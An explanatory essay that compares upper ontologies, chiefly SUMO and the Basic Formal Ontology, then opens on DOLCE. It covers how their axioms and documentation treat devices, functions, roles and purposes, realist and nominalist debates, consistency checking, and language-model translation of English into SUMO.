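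Concepts that partly overlapped took the most work to merge. Sowa's "class" meant something like a natural kind, while the "set" of set theory can be any collection. The two behave alike in most respects, but Niles and Pease kept both and defined a class as a set with one or more properties that a thing must have to belong to it. They then put relations under classes, because the relation "mother" is supposed to express biological motherhood, not just list pairs of mothers and children. Guarino made a similar complaint about treating "above" as a list.

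### What to keep and what to drop

One concept Niles and Pease left out was Sowa's "Mediating Entity", which comes from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce. It covers anything that brings two other things into a relationship, as a contract does with a buyer and a seller. They allow that it may be philosophically indispensable, but they found it hard to justify in an engineering ontology. They admit that such judgements are somewhat subjective and compare them to legal decisions, which matter even though judges have to use discretion. An ontology designed to describe contracts or diplomacy might well have kept it.

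They also claimed to have removed every distinction of purely philosophical interest. Some philosophical questions affect the axioms, though, and people on the mailing list argued heatedly about one of them, whether objects and processes are different kinds of thing. On the 3D view (endurantism), an object is wholly present whenever it exists. All of a wooden block is on the table at noon, and all of it is there at one o'clock. A process has parts at different times, so at half-time only the first half of a football match has happened. On the 4D view (perdurantism), everything extends through time as it does through space. The block is a long "space-time worm", and the thing on the table at noon is one slice of it. Blocks then differ from football matches only in degree.

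The two views lead to different records. Suppose a plank is straight on Monday and warped on Friday. In a 3D vocabulary, one plank has both properties, so each statement needs a time or the two will conflict. In a 4D vocabulary, the Monday part of the plank is straight and the Friday part is warped, and these statements don't conflict because they describe different things. A company that keeps its records in 4D form would have to translate them before using them with a 3D ontology.

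Niles and Pease adopted the 3D view by making Object and Process disjoint, so nothing can be both. They did this because they wanted to include the Process Specification Language, an existing formal theory of processes, along with theories of parts and wholes that assume a substantial notion of an object. The choice therefore depended on what was available to merge, not on an argument about the nature of blocks. The documentation in an early source file, the SUO Working Group's *SUMO (Suggested Upper Merged Ontology)*, adds that each object has a lifespan, which is a process with the same location and duration as the object. Together with the disjointness axiom, this commits anyone who records one block on the table to two things in the same place, the block and its lifespan.

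That choice is hard to reconcile with the aim of a language that makes no claims about the world. A user who thinks a block is just a very slow process can't say so in SUMO without contradicting an axiom. As a remedy, the logician Chris Menzel suggested arranging the rival theories as modules in a lattice with SUMO at the top. Each path downward would be consistent, although different paths would contradict each other. This could help with representing time, where Allen's axioms use intervals and some applications need points. It could not help the 4D camp while the disjointness axiom stayed in the top node, because every path starts there.

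Niles and Pease also needed a list of the kinds of process, but found very little to guide them. The Process Specification Language describes how processes work in general but does not sort them into kinds. So they turned to a book by linguist Beth Levin, which classifies more than 3,000 English verbs into 48 main groups. They discarded groups that describe static conditions or seem to reflect only grammar, such as verbs that take a certain kind of complement, and wrote axioms for the rest. A later version of SUMO describes some of its process classes only as "originally inspired" by Levin's groups.

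One of the working group's aims was to help programs interpret English, so English verbs were a reasonable place to look for processes. But verbs reflect what people care about. By November 2001 SUMO had a class of grooming processes, which is a natural grouping for anyone sorting verbs like "comb" and "shave" but would probably not appear in a list of processes drawn up by chemists.

### From a kettle to a person

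Niles and Pease wrote English documentation for SUMO's terms as well as axioms, and the two often differ in how much they express. The term Device is a good example. In the text of 30 November 2001, SUMO's *Device* entry describes a device as an artifact with a purpose, namely to serve as an instrument in some type of task. The corresponding axiom requires only that some process has the device as an instrument:

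- If d is a device, then there is a process p such that d is an instrument of p.

The table follows the terms that this documentation leads to, in the 2001 text.

| Term | English documentation | What the axioms require |
|---|---|---|
| Device | an artifact with the purpose of being an instrument in a type of task | some process has it as an instrument |
| Artifact | an object with separable parts, the product of an intentional process | some process has it as a result |
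| Making | a kind of creation that yields an artifact or a type of artifact | it has some artifact as a result |
| IntentionalProcess | a process that a cognitive agent deliberately starts | it has a cognitive agent; any agent of it is cognitive and has a purpose for it |
| CognitiveAgent | a sentient agent with responsibilities, able to reason and plan | whatever is the agent of learning or of an intentional process is one |

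SUMO's English descriptions imply that somebody meant to make a kettle. A kettle is a device, so it is an artifact. According to SUMO's *Artifact* entry, an artifact is the product of an intentional process, and SUMO's *EducationalProcess comparison table* describes an intentional process as one that a cognitive agent deliberately set in motion.

The axioms in these entries do not support that conclusion. They imply that some process produced the kettle, but not that the process was a making, because the axiom about making only lets us infer an artifact from a making, not a making from an artifact. Even if a user adds that a making produced the kettle, it does not follow that the making was intentional, because SUMO's *Making* entry places making under creation, which is a kind of process, and not under intentional processes. Only the last step follows, because the axioms repeated in SUMO's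 *ExerciseProcess* entry imply that any process declared intentional has a cognitive agent with a purpose.

So the axiom for Device is weaker than the documentation. A rock frozen into the base of a glacier came from some process and is the instrument with which the ice scratches the valley floor, and the two axioms do not rule out calling it a device. The axiom is also too strong in another respect. A fire extinguisher might hang on a wall for ten years and then go to the scrapyard unused. It had a purpose throughout, but no process ever had it as an instrument, so by the axiom it was not a device. In the terms of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, the entry is both incomplete and unsound. The unsoundness seems more serious, since much safety equipment is installed in the hope that nobody will need it.

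SUMO does have a formal relation for purpose, *hasPurposeForAgent*, which connects a thing, a statement and an agent. Its entry defines it as "a cognitive attitude of an agent" towards something physical. For example, the purpose of a kettle for its owner is that there should be hot water. According to the documentation, first-order logic is unreliable when applied to the statement. Suppose the purpose of a lamp, for Ana, is that her desk should be lit, and her desk happens to be the heaviest thing in the room. First-order logic always allows "the heaviest thing in the room" to replace "her desk", but it does not follow that the purpose of the lamp, for Ana, is that the heaviest thing in the room should be lit. This difficulty may explain why the axiom for Device requires only a process.

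Where the 2001 axioms do use purpose, they bring agents in with it. In SUMO, every organ has a purpose, and whatever has a purpose has it for some agent. The existence of a snail's heart therefore implies an agent for whom the heart has a purpose. The agent could be the snail, but if purposes are cognitive attitudes, the snail would need an attitude towards its heart. (The Basic Formal Ontology avoids this by treating a function as a disposition that evolution or design has given to a thing.)

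The axiom about learning makes anything that is the agent of learning a cognitive agent. The documentation in SUMO's *CognitiveAgent* entry equates that term with "essentially the legal/ethical notion of a person", and suggests that chimpanzees, dolphins and some extraterrestrials might qualify. If a biologist records a sea slug as the agent of its own learning, a program can therefore deduce that the slug is a person in this sense. A programmer who records that a spam filter learns would get the same result.

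### What a prover and a language model take from the entry

In SUMO, documentation is a relation that connects a term with a string of English. A theorem prover that receives the whole entry for Device treats the sentence about purpose as a single symbol with no internal structure, so replacing that sentence with an unrelated one would not change what else the prover can derive. From the statement that k is a device, it can deduce that k has a location, that k is not a process, that some process produced k, and that k is an instrument in some process.

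It can also deduce that k holds together in one piece, although the English entry does not suggest this. SUMO places devices and all other artifacts under "self-connected objects", whose parts are all directly or indirectly connected. Niles and Pease give a toolkit as an example of a collection, and in SUMO nothing can be both a collection and a self-connected object. Under these definitions, no toolkit is an artifact, even though people manufacture toolkits.

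A language model would presumably interpret the same entry quite differently, relating the word "purpose" to a great deal of human writing about kettles, cooks and manufacturers. It would probably conclude, correctly, that a kettle has designers and that an unused fire extinguisher is still a device. But it might give too little weight to the axiom and fail to infer that programs using SUMO will not classify the extinguisher as a device.

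*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of methods for translating English into logic, makes part of this difference explicit by treating an ontology as a pair, Ω = ⟨σ, L⟩, where σ contains the symbols and L gives each one a meaning in natural language. This notion is thinner than Gruber's because it doesn't include the axioms. Most published translation systems omit L, so a reader has to infer from context what the symbols mean. A theorem prover uses only σ and the axioms, whereas a language model depends heavily on L, though even without the documentation it could still draw on the English word "Device".

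This matters for a restricted AI meant to have no human model. The entry for Device gives a prover no information about what people want, so the prover can't distinguish a kettle from the rock in the glacier. A language model can, because it has already learned about people from other sources, and removing the documentation from SUMO would not remove that knowledge.

### Purposes in later versions

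Much of SUMO's information about purpose is still in the English documentation rather than the formal statements. In a 2025 copy of SUMO, the *Sieve* entry in Sigma KEE, the software SUMO's developers use to browse and edit it, describes a sieve as a device for removing unwanted substances from desirable ones through its holes. The formal class statement puts sieves only under porous containers. "Unwanted" is difficult to capture because whether a sieve full of flour holds back the waste or the product depends on what the baker is making, which can't be determined from a description of the holes. Similarly, the documentation for *Stove* mentions pots and pans of food, while the class statements classify a stove as a heating device and a major appliance.

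Other entries do state a purpose formally. In Sigma KEE's *Term Intersection* listing from 2026, a rule for the class Protecting gives every act of protecting the purpose of preventing or hindering damage or crime that would affect some object. The rule uses the variable ?OBJ for the protected object, but in one place, where it should state that the act affects ?OBJ, it has the class name Object instead. Read literally, the rule makes affecting the class of all objects part of the purpose of protecting. This seems to be a slip. It need not cause a contradiction, so a prover could use the rule for years without anyone noticing, just as a prover would have reported no error in Gruber's theorem that 6 feet is not 2 yards.

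Rules can also omit things that readers take for granted. In *Semantic Modeling with SUMO*, Allen (2020) examined the rule for Bakery, which requires a bakery to bake food for humans and to sell it. The rule does not mention an oven, and Allen found it unclear where the boundaries of a bakery lie. The omission matters for the small simulations he was building in Python, because a program that simulates baking needs an oven, but it would not matter for a program that sorts businesses by type. For his simulated petrol engine, he checked after each change that the engine was in only one of its states, on or off, instead of attempting general theorem proving. This is similar to how software testers check a program against its requirements.

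### Looking for contradictions

A merger of so many theories is likely to contain contradictions, and a single one would allow a prover to conclude both that whales are fish and that they are not. Pease, now at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has worked on this problem for years with people who build theorem provers. He published a paper with Schulz, Sutcliffe and Urban in 2017 on detecting inconsistencies in large first-order knowledge bases, and another with Schulz in 2022 on finding and repairing contradictions. Outside Pease's group, Álvez, Lucio and Rigau reworked much of SUMO into Adimen-SUMO, a first-order version suited to provers. Allen cites their 2019 framework for evaluating ontologies based on SUMO.

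A contradiction proves that the ontology is faulty, but a week of searching without finding one does not prove that it is consistent, because no general procedure can do that for every consistent first-order theory. Bayerkuhnlein and Wolter (2025) point out that the size of a large knowledge base and the computation that automated proof requires limit what provers can do with it.

Articulate Software's *Knowledge base statistics* (2026) lists 15,784 terms and 218,952 axioms for SUMO on 21 May 2026, up from 15,459 and 213,430 five months earlier in *Knowledge base statistics* (2025). The project's home page still gives about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms for SUMO and its domain ontologies together. The totals probably differ because they cover different sets of files and because only some of them count labels and documentation. About a quarter of the axioms in the May 2026 count are linguistic.

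By that count, SUMO has about 14 axioms per term, more than the ten that the working group planned. But 211,288 of the entries are simple facts, such as that a stove is a heating device. Only 7,575 are rules, fewer than one for every two terms. For many terms, the home page's statement that "all terms are formally defined" can therefore be true only in the weak sense that a place in the hierarchy counts as a definition. Such a definition does not give a program enough information to decide whether something is a sieve.

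More than a quarter of the rules (2,022) go beyond first-order logic, so an ordinary first-order prover cannot use them as they stand. They include 126 rules that Articulate Software labels epistemic, about what agents know or believe, and 106 it labels deontic, about what agents must or may do. These are the parts of SUMO most obviously about people and among the hardest to reason with automatically.

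SUMO's coverage also reflects its users' needs. In July 2026, Sigma KEE's *Manifest* lists component files that include four on military matters, one on naval modelling and one on weapons of mass destruction, as well as files on hotels, dining and the world's airports. The same list includes ten automatic warnings about duplicates, among them a repeated label for insomnia and a repeated statement that cyanobacteria are photoautotrophs. Duplicates do no logical harm and are the easiest mistakes to catch, since a program can find them by comparing lines of text.

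Some faults in the axioms can be found only by comparing them with the documentation. The 2001 axiom for continuous objects, such as water and clay, makes every part of a body of water an instance of water. In the prose, Niles and Pease limit this to parts above "an unspecified level of granularity", because a hydrogen atom is a part of the water but is not water, but the axiom omits this limit. A theorem prover would find the fault only if someone also added axioms stating that water contains hydrogen atoms and that these are not water.

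### Translating English into SUMO

SUMO's developers now want language models to translate ordinary English into SUMO's terms, so that a prover can reason with the result. The main difficulty is that most of the terms' names are English words or are made of them. Thompson, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Terms from an Ontology for use in Autoformalization*, found that what a model has learned about an English word interferes with the meaning and grammar of the formal term that resembles it. The model may also invent plausible terms. An extended version of the work, *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models* (2025), gives the example of "BatAnimal" in place of SUMO's "BatMammal".

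Their remedy is to change how the model splits up its input, so that it treats a SUMO term as a unit separate from the English words inside it. In a way, this makes the model more like a prover, which would work the same if "Device" were renamed "X17". But the model still has to match English sentences to the right term, and it can learn to do this only from the documentation or from examples. SUMO's developers have published a set of training examples for this purpose, the *Language to Logic Corpus*.

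*Formalizing Natural Language*, a 2025 paper by the same group, describes the whole system. A language model turns English sentences into higher-order axioms. A theorem prover then checks that the growing knowledge base is still consistent and answers questions from it with proofs. Users can see from the proofs which axioms an answer depends on. By the group's count, SUMO by then contained over 230,000 axioms.

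However, a consistency check catches only translations that contradict something already in SUMO. Suppose the model translates "The hiker opened the tin with a stone" and records the stone as a device. This doesn't contradict the 2001 axioms, because some process produced the stone and the stone was the instrument in opening the tin. Detecting the mistake would require the information that nobody made the stone for opening tins, but purpose is mentioned only in the English, not in the axiom.

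## The Basic Formal Ontology and its claim to describe reality

In SUMO, the purpose of a kettle appears mainly in the English documentation. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a much smaller upper ontology that dates from 2002, has a formal category for purposes, called functions. Niles and Pease wanted SUMO to supply a language without making claims about the nature of the world, but Smith and Ceusters (2010) argue in *Ontological realism* that ontologies for science should represent the reality that science describes. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, is the best-known of BFO's developers, and Werner Ceusters works on medical records at the same university.

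BFO has only 38 classes, none specific to a subject such as physics, medicine or psychology (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, *Basic Formal Ontology*, 2021). The small size is deliberate. In *Function, role and disposition in Basic Formal Ontology*, Arp and Smith explain that terms like "cell" and "plant" belong in separate ontologies, which specialists write and attach beneath BFO's categories.

### Classifying a hammer

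BFO divides all particular things into continuants, such as a hammer, and occurrents, such as the hammering of a nail, much as SUMO's 3D view separates objects from processes.

Continuants can be independent or dependent. The hammer is independent, while its weight is dependent because it can exist only as the weight of something. Another hammer may weigh the same, but it has its own weight, and the first hammer's weight cannot transfer to it. Some dependent continuants, such as the text of a safety leaflet, can exist in many copies.

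BFO separates qualities, which a thing exhibits all the time, from "realizable" entities such as dispositions, functions and roles, which it exhibits only in certain processes.

| In the carpenter's workshop | Category in BFO | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the hammer | object (independent continuant) | it needs no bearer |
| its weight | quality | the hammer has it at every moment |
| the wooden handle's flammability | disposition | it comes from the make-up of the wood but shows only in a fire |
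| its capacity to drive nails | function | somebody designed the hammer for this |
| its place as an exhibit, if a museum acquires it | role | it depends on the museum and not on the hammer's make-up |
| the hammering | process (occurrent) | it has a beginning, a middle and an end |
| the text of the safety leaflet | generically dependent continuant | it can exist in many copies |

In *Functions in Basic Formal Ontology*, Spear, Ceusters and Smith (2016) find four entities behind the truth that there is a round apple. Two are particulars, the apple and its own roundness. The other two are the universals, or types, apple and roundness, which can each have many instances. These commitments go well beyond Quine's, since he held that we can say some dogs are white without accepting whiteness as an entity.

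Smith and Ceusters give an example of what the extra entities are good for. If a clinic records that Werner has a headache as has_a_headache(Werner), the only thing the record refers to is Werner. Nobody can add that the headache lasted two hours or that he took aspirin for it, because the record contains no headache to attach these facts to. They prefer to write:

∃x (instantiates(x, headache) ∧ inheres(x, Werner))

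This means that some x is a headache and Werner has x. A program can now store the duration of x or link x to a treatment.

### Electrons and the King of Spain's animals

Smith and Ceusters developed their method because successful ontologies were recreating the data silos that ontologies were supposed to eliminate. Each research group was building its own. They wanted each scientific field to have one "reference ontology" containing the vocabulary of the field's settled part. "Settled" here means roughly what scientists in the field currently take for granted, which is not necessarily known to be true.

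Builders of a reference ontology should assume that each of its general terms refers to a type in reality. Smith and Ceusters call this an assumption "for heuristic purposes" and accept that it may be false for any given term. If scientists discover that a term refers to nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the builders withdraw it.

In the Basic Formal Ontology, "electron", "planet", "organism" and "death" name universals, but "organism belonging to the King of Spain" and "thing that is either a fly or a music box" do not. Electrons resemble one another because of what they are, whereas the king's organisms are grouped only by their relation to him. If he sold a horse, it would leave the group without itself changing.

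Logic alone cannot produce new types either. "Fly" and "music box" may each name a type without "fly or music box" naming one. This restriction is meant to keep different groups' data compatible. Combining two terms freely with "and", "or" and "not" gives 16 logically distinct results, and three terms give 256, so without the restriction different groups would pick different combinations.

Smith and Ceusters admit that there is no simple method for recognizing a type. They leave the decision to the scientists in each field, who keep the terms that prove useful in stating their theories. The ontologist mainly tidies up the result, for instance by giving every term exactly one parent in the hierarchy that people maintain by hand.

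Users can still define the excluded terms from terms that do name types. A "thing that has been measured" is a thing that was the target of an act of measurement, and an ontology that covered ownership could define the king's organisms similarly. So the restriction affects where a term goes in the hierarchy more than what users can say.

The official version of BFO counts far more than the discoveries of natural science as types. ISO/IEC's *Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 2* (2021), the international standard for BFO, lists "traffic law", "organization" and "mortgage contract" as examples of universals alongside "electron". "Pet", "lathe operator" and "mortgagee" are only "defined classes", collections that somebody has marked out by a condition. This fits the earlier distinction, since a cat can stop being a pet without ceasing to be a cat, while a mortgage contract is a mortgage contract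 because of what it is. But no scientist discovered mortgage contracts in a laboratory. People created them, so a realist ontology that includes them describes a reality that partly consists of human arrangements. (The standard explains "mortgagee" as a person with a mortgage, which most readers will take to mean the borrower. In law it is the lender.)

### Numbers, unicorns and things not yet built

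Smith and Ceusters describe particulars as things that exist in space and time, which makes the number 7 hard to classify. It has no location, so it is not a particular in their sense. If it is a type, it needs instances, and it is unclear what they would be. The hierarchy that Arp and Smith print divides everything into continuants and occurrents and, unlike SUMO, has no branch for abstract things.

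The standard has a section on quantities and mathematical entities because every ontology in the series has to document how it covers them. A designer can at least treat a written numeral as information, which BFO accommodates as a generically dependent continuant, but this doesn't cover the number itself, since "7" and "VII" are different numerals for the same number. A hospital database needs only the numerals and can leave arithmetic to other software, whereas an ontology of mathematics would need the numbers. The absence of numbers from BFO isn't necessarily a mistake about reality, since philosophers still disagree about whether numbers exist, as *To be more concrete about abstracta and concreta* notes.

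The "principle of instantiation" is meant to keep things that don't exist out of reference ontologies. It allows a term only if there is experimental evidence that the term has had instances. This admits dinosaurs, which once existed, but not unicorns. An ontology for psychiatry can still include people's beliefs about unicorns, because those beliefs exist. If a patient starts talking about something called "Murther", the psychiatrist can reserve an identifier for it and withdraw the identifier if Murther turns out to be imaginary.

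The Higgs boson was a harder case in 2010, because physicists were still looking for it. Smith and Ceusters wanted such terms kept in separate "application ontologies" until there was evidence for what they described. Physicists announced the discovery in 2012, and the term could then move into a reference ontology, although the particles themselves had not changed. The contents of a realist ontology therefore depend on what people know. This is compatible with realism, since people can discover things that already existed. But it is in tension with the advice to exclude terms like "known allergy" because they refer covertly to the state of our knowledge.

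Plans are harder to handle than unicorns, because engineers and chemists spend much of their time on things that do not exist yet. A company may want to describe a molecule that nobody has synthesized and compare it with alternatives that nobody ever will synthesize. Smith and Ceusters again suggest an application ontology with reserved terms. They also concede that a formal treatment of names for merely planned things, such as babies not yet conceived, seems to require possible worlds. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that relying on possible worlds gives DOLCE, an upper ontology designed around human language and cognition, no advantage for science. Work on the topic was still appearing in 2025, including *About the Unreal*.

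### A hammer, a stone and a heart

People enter BFO most directly through functions and roles. The 2015 version, BFO 2.0, explains the three realizable categories roughly as follows:

- A disposition exists because of its bearer's physical make-up. The bearer cannot lose it without changing physically, and it shows itself in particular physical circumstances.
- A role exists because its bearer is in physical, social or institutional circumstances that it need not be in. The bearer can lose the role without changing physically.
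- A function is a disposition with a certain history. The bearer has the relevant make-up because it came into being, through evolution or intentional design, in order to do something.

BFO's developers call their explanations of these categories "elucidations" because they consider the categories too basic to define strictly. The category terms are primitive, so part of their meaning depends on examples.

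| | Hammer | Stone used as a hammer | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | to drive nails | to drive nails | to pump blood |
| Function | to drive nails | none | to pump blood |
| Source of the function | the designer's intention | | the evolution of hearts |
| Possible role | doorstop | hammer | a lion's dinner |

The definition covers both cases that were problems for SUMO. The unused fire extinguisher has its function from the day it leaves the factory, and the snail's heart has one, without any designer or user, because pumping blood helped the snail's ancestors survive. In Arp and Smith's examples, a heart can also be a lion's dinner or a museum prop, but these are roles rather than functions.

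For artifacts, whether something has a function or only a role depends largely on people. A stone may drive nails as well as a hammer does, and for the same physical reasons, but nobody made it for that, so the person who picks it up gives it only a role. Spear and colleagues take the same view of a smooth lakeside rock used as a paperweight. A factory-made stone paperweight has the function of holding down paper, even if the two are physically alike.

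Their drug example is more surprising. Suppose a company makes a drug to cure disease A, and doctors then find that it also cures disease B. The pills already in the warehouse have only a role in curing B, while chemically identical pills made later to cure B have that as their function.

An artifact's physical make-up determines what it can do, and its maker's intention determines which of these things is its function. A program with a complete physical description of a hammer and a stone could predict that both will drive nails, but it could not work out that only the hammer is for driving nails. It could look this up in a catalogue without a model of the designer, but only if someone had already recorded it there.

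A bacterium can have a role in causing an infection, and worker bees have roles in a hive, but Arp and Smith note that many prominent roles depend on social ascription. A stone marks a boundary only because neighbours or a court treat it as a boundary marker. Spear and colleagues regard office-holders as a difficult case. BFO generally allows only artifacts and parts of organisms to have functions, so the "powers and functions" of the US President cannot be functions of the person holding the office. BFO's developers had begun to deal with such cases because the ontology was spreading from biology to management, intelligence and defence.

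Another difficulty is whether a broken thing keeps its function. In Arp and Smith's account, an attic fan with a missing screw still has its function but can't perform it until someone repairs it. Five years later, Spear and colleagues discussed lungs so diseased that they have lost every disposition to supply oxygen. Since a function is a disposition, they concluded that such lungs no longer have the function. If they still count as lungs, they are only "supposed to" have it. This keeps the theory consistent, but a hospital engineer who searches a database for everything with the function of pumping blood would miss a pump that has failed completely, which may be the one that most needs attention.

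A function can also disappear without any physical change. Spear and colleagues imagine a species in which a better system for controlling blood sugar gradually replaces the old one. The old system can keep the same structure and dispositions but lose the function, because it no longer explains why the animals survive. They therefore revised an earlier claim that losing a function always involves a physical change. This weakens the contrast with roles, which a thing can also lose without changing physically. The remaining difference is that a function, unlike a role, helps explain why its bearer exists.

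### Makers and users

BFO's account of function uses the word "artifact" without defining it. In *Artifactual Functions*, Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024) try to define it by separating what people make from what people use. A "canonical artifact" is something that somebody intentionally produced for a purpose. A "usefact" is something that somebody intends to use for a purpose other than the one it was made for, if it was made for any. A hammer is a canonical artifact, a stone that somebody intends to use as a hammer is a usefact, and a hammer used to prop open a door is both.

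They distinguish the two formally by whether the object gains a new capacity. A lump of clay can't hold water until a potter shapes and dries it, so the potter has intentionally given it a new disposition. A pebble could already hold down paper before anyone thought of using it for that. The user's decision adds a role, but whenever the pebble performs that role, it also exercises the disposition it had all along.

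The test is less clear for objects that people only improve. Suppose someone chips the stone to make it easier to grip. The stone could already drive nails, so that capacity isn't new. Whether the stone is now a canonical artifact depends on whether driving nails with a firm grip counts as a separate capacity, and the definition gives no rule for counting capacities.

The companion paper by Toyoshima, Barton and colleagues, *The interconnection between artifacts and realizable entities*, makes the human element explicit. The pebble's role as a paperweight can cease to exist when the user's intention does, so a database entry that calls the pebble a paperweight could become false while the pebble lies untouched on the same papers. The paper treats an intention as a disposition to act that results from the interaction of beliefs and desires. A program would need at least a simple model of a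 human to apply this analysis fully.

BFO's definition of function also depends on what counts as "coming into being", which raises an old philosophical question about identity. If the clay continues to exist when the potter shapes it and nothing new comes into being, the pot has no function in BFO's sense. If the pot is a new object, it does have a function, which is to hold water. Toyoshima and colleagues conclude that BFO's definition seems to assume the second view.

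Amulets are even harder to account for. The philosopher Marc Artiga objected to tying functions to physical make-up because an amulet's function is to bring luck, which no physical structure could support. By BFO's definition, an amulet has no such function. Toyoshima and colleagues consider Koslicki and Massin's proposal that amulets have a "placebo capacity", the capacity to satisfy a person's desire for luck if that person believes the amulet works. A museum could use this to explain why amulets belong together in its catalogue, but the explanation refers to what their owners believed and wanted.

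### Merrill's objection

Merrill (2010) published two critiques of Smith and Ceusters's realism in the same year. He agreed with many of their criticisms of medical vocabularies and saw merit in some of their advice, but argued that the advice neither follows from their realism nor requires it. He criticized the claim that types exist in reality, which nominalists deny because they hold that only individual things exist. A nominalist could give designers the same advice, such as to give each term one parent and to demand evidence before adding it.

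Smith and Ceusters replied that ontological realism is "a methodology, and not a doctrine", and that it has no logical connection with the philosophical claim that types exist. A nominalist can read every mention of a type as a remark about scientists' beliefs or their use of words, and still benefit from the method. Some of their own users are nominalists. Smith and Ceusters compare upper ontologies to traffic laws, which are useful as common standards "even if they are selected arbitrarily". It does not matter whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, provided that everyone does the same.

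This reply concedes much of what Merrill wanted. If an arbitrary rule would work as long as everybody followed it, the success of BFO's rules is no evidence that they match the structure of reality. The headache example points the same way. Instead of saying that x instantiates the type headache, a nominalist can write:

∃x (Headache(x) ∧ inheres(x, Werner))

Here "Headache" is an ordinary predicate, which need not refer to anything. The clinic can still record how long x lasted and what Werner took for it, because those records require individual headaches but not a headache type.

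The answer may also depend on which version of BFO people use. Smith and Ceusters proposed a form of logic whose terms can refer to universals, and by Quine's test anyone who says in it that a universal exists is committed to universals. Most ontology software uses the simpler Web Ontology Language, OWL. In a message to fellow BFO developers, *Proposed label change 'entity' -> 'particular' in BFO-2020 OWL*, Ruttenberg (2022) pointed out that the OWL version's domain of discourse does not include classes. By the same test, a hospital that adopts only this version is therefore committed to individual hearts and headaches but not to the universals heart and headache.

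Smith and Ceusters still maintain that designers make fewer mistakes if they think about things in the world instead of concepts. Their main evidence is a thesaurus from the US National Cancer Institute that confused words with the things they stand for, as if someone had written that swimming is healthy and has two vowels. They also quote Harold Solbrig, an expert on medical vocabularies who was not fully persuaded at first, but became convinced that the approach "(mostly) worked" by working through their criticisms of the thesaurus. This is reasonable evidence that the thesaurus was badly made, but it doesn't show that realism was the cure. Smith and Ceusters accept that the errors might only call for a more careful theory of concepts.

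A fairer test would give two teams the same material and the same rules about parents and definitions, and tell only one of them to represent reality. The number of projects using BFO can't replace such a test. Smith and Ceusters reported some 75 in the life sciences in 2010, and Otte and colleagues counted over 350 in all fields in 2021, but a shared vocabulary becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, whatever its merits. Smith and Ceusters themselves recommend following whichever good ontology came first.

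Merrill was not satisfied by the reply. In his second paper, he alleges "fundamental incoherencies" in the realist approach, but also proposes an alternative that would allow much of what Smith and Ceusters hoped to achieve. In practice, the remaining dispute is about borderline terms, such as Smith and Ceusters's example of "race". Scientists disagree about whether the word names a type or a mere collection of people, so telling designers to include only real types does not help them here. The designers can wait for agreement, or define the term by how a particular census used it.

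### The standard and its users

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published the BFO standard in November 2021. It presents BFO as an English text for people, an OWL version that software can check quickly, and a version in Common Logic, a more expressive language that handles time and parthood better. The developers had to show that the Common Logic version is consistent, explain how the OWL version can be interpreted in it, and specify how a domain ontology can conform to BFO, for example by placing its own terms beneath BFO's.

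According to Ruttenberg, the series of standards to which BFO now belongs defines an entity as "anything perceivable or conceivable". Smith and Ceusters had mocked an earlier ISO document on terminology for a similar definition. It defined an object as "anything perceived or conceived", which put unicorns on the same level as rivers, and they called the outlook behind it "International Standard Bad Philosophy". The newer definition does little harm, since Ruttenberg could think of nothing that follows from it.

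The stated purpose of BFO is to let different information systems exchange data. Biomedical researchers want this so that they can combine experimental results from many laboratories. Smith and Ceusters also mention hospitals' reports of adverse events and the treatment of antibiotic-resistant infections. ISO/IEC add engineering, sustainable development, the military and intelligence, and some of the standard's examples reflect these newer uses. "Lathe operator" would be useful to a factory, and "target", which the standard explains as a thing or process that is targeted, would be useful to an army. A bridge becomes a target because of somebody's plan, so a physical survey of the bridge would not reveal that it is one. For such users, much of the reality that BFO has to describe consists of people's jobs, duties and intentions.

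By 2025, more than 600 domain ontologies used BFO. Wide adoption doesn't establish whether two experts would place the same term in the same category, which researchers have had to test separately. Recent projects also go well beyond biology. *BZKO* (2026) describes an ontology for a card index of German compensation records from after the Second World War. Compensation claims exist because people passed a law, so they have more in common with mortgage contracts than with electrons. The designers started from the contents of the cards and chose BFO to reduce ambiguity in their modelling decisions. They connected their ontology to BFO through NFDIcore, an intermediate ontology for German research data, so that other projects could use the results.

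BFO has well-established competitors. *Foundational ontologies in action* (2022) invited the developers of seven upper ontologies, including BFO, to model the same set of cases. *Constraining ontology mappings using metaphysical choices* (2026) cites a comparison of BFO with the Information Exchange Standard, another framework for sharing data. *gUFO* (2026) reports that ISO has approved a rival, the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), for publication as a draft standard in the same series as BFO. The designers of an ontology for sustainability already have one version that fits BFO and another that fits UFO.

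## DOLCE, an upper ontology of common-sense categories

Guarino and his colleagues at the Laboratory for Applied Ontology in Trento, Italy, developed DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, to set out the categories that people already use when they think and talk about everyday things. Smith and Ceusters, by contrast, wanted scientific ontologies to represent the reality that science describes.

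Masolo, Borgo and colleagues (2003) give the fullest account of DOLCE in *WonderWeb Deliverable D18 Ontology Library (final)*, a report for a European project on the Semantic Web, the plan to publish web data in a form that programs can interpret. They describe DOLCE's categories as "cognitive artifacts ultimately depending on human perception, cultural imprints and social conventions". They claim no special scientific standing for them and acknowledge a "cognitive bias".

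They also planned DOLCE as part of a library of upper ontologies that made different choices, not as a universal standard. Each project could pick one and see how it differed from the rest. DOLCE came first, and BFO and OCHRE joined it. DOLCE has become an international standard anyway, as ISO's *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 3*, in the same series as BFO. According to the Laboratory for Applied Ontology, it has remained stable since its first release in 2002/2003, and Oliver Kutz and Till Mossakowski have proved that its axioms are consistent.

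### Endurants, perdurants, qualities and abstracts

The 2003 version has 37 categories, about as many as BFO. The most general one, "particular", covers everything in the ontology and divides into four subcategories.

DOLCE's endurants and perdurants correspond to BFO's continuants and occurrents. A book is an endurant, and somebody's reading of it is a perdurant. According to the axioms, every endurant takes part in at least one perdurant, if only its own life, and every perdurant has a participant whenever it is going on. Statements about an endurant's parts must specify a time, because a cat's tail may be part of the cat before an accident but not after it. Statements about a perdurant's parts, such as that someone's youth is part of their life, need no time.

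Masolo and colleagues add that they are not committed to both kinds really existing. But by Quine's test, anyone who asserts the axioms is committed to both, and also to merely possible things, because the variables range over everything that could exist. The disclaimer makes sense only if users read each axiom as if it began with "as people ordinarily see it".

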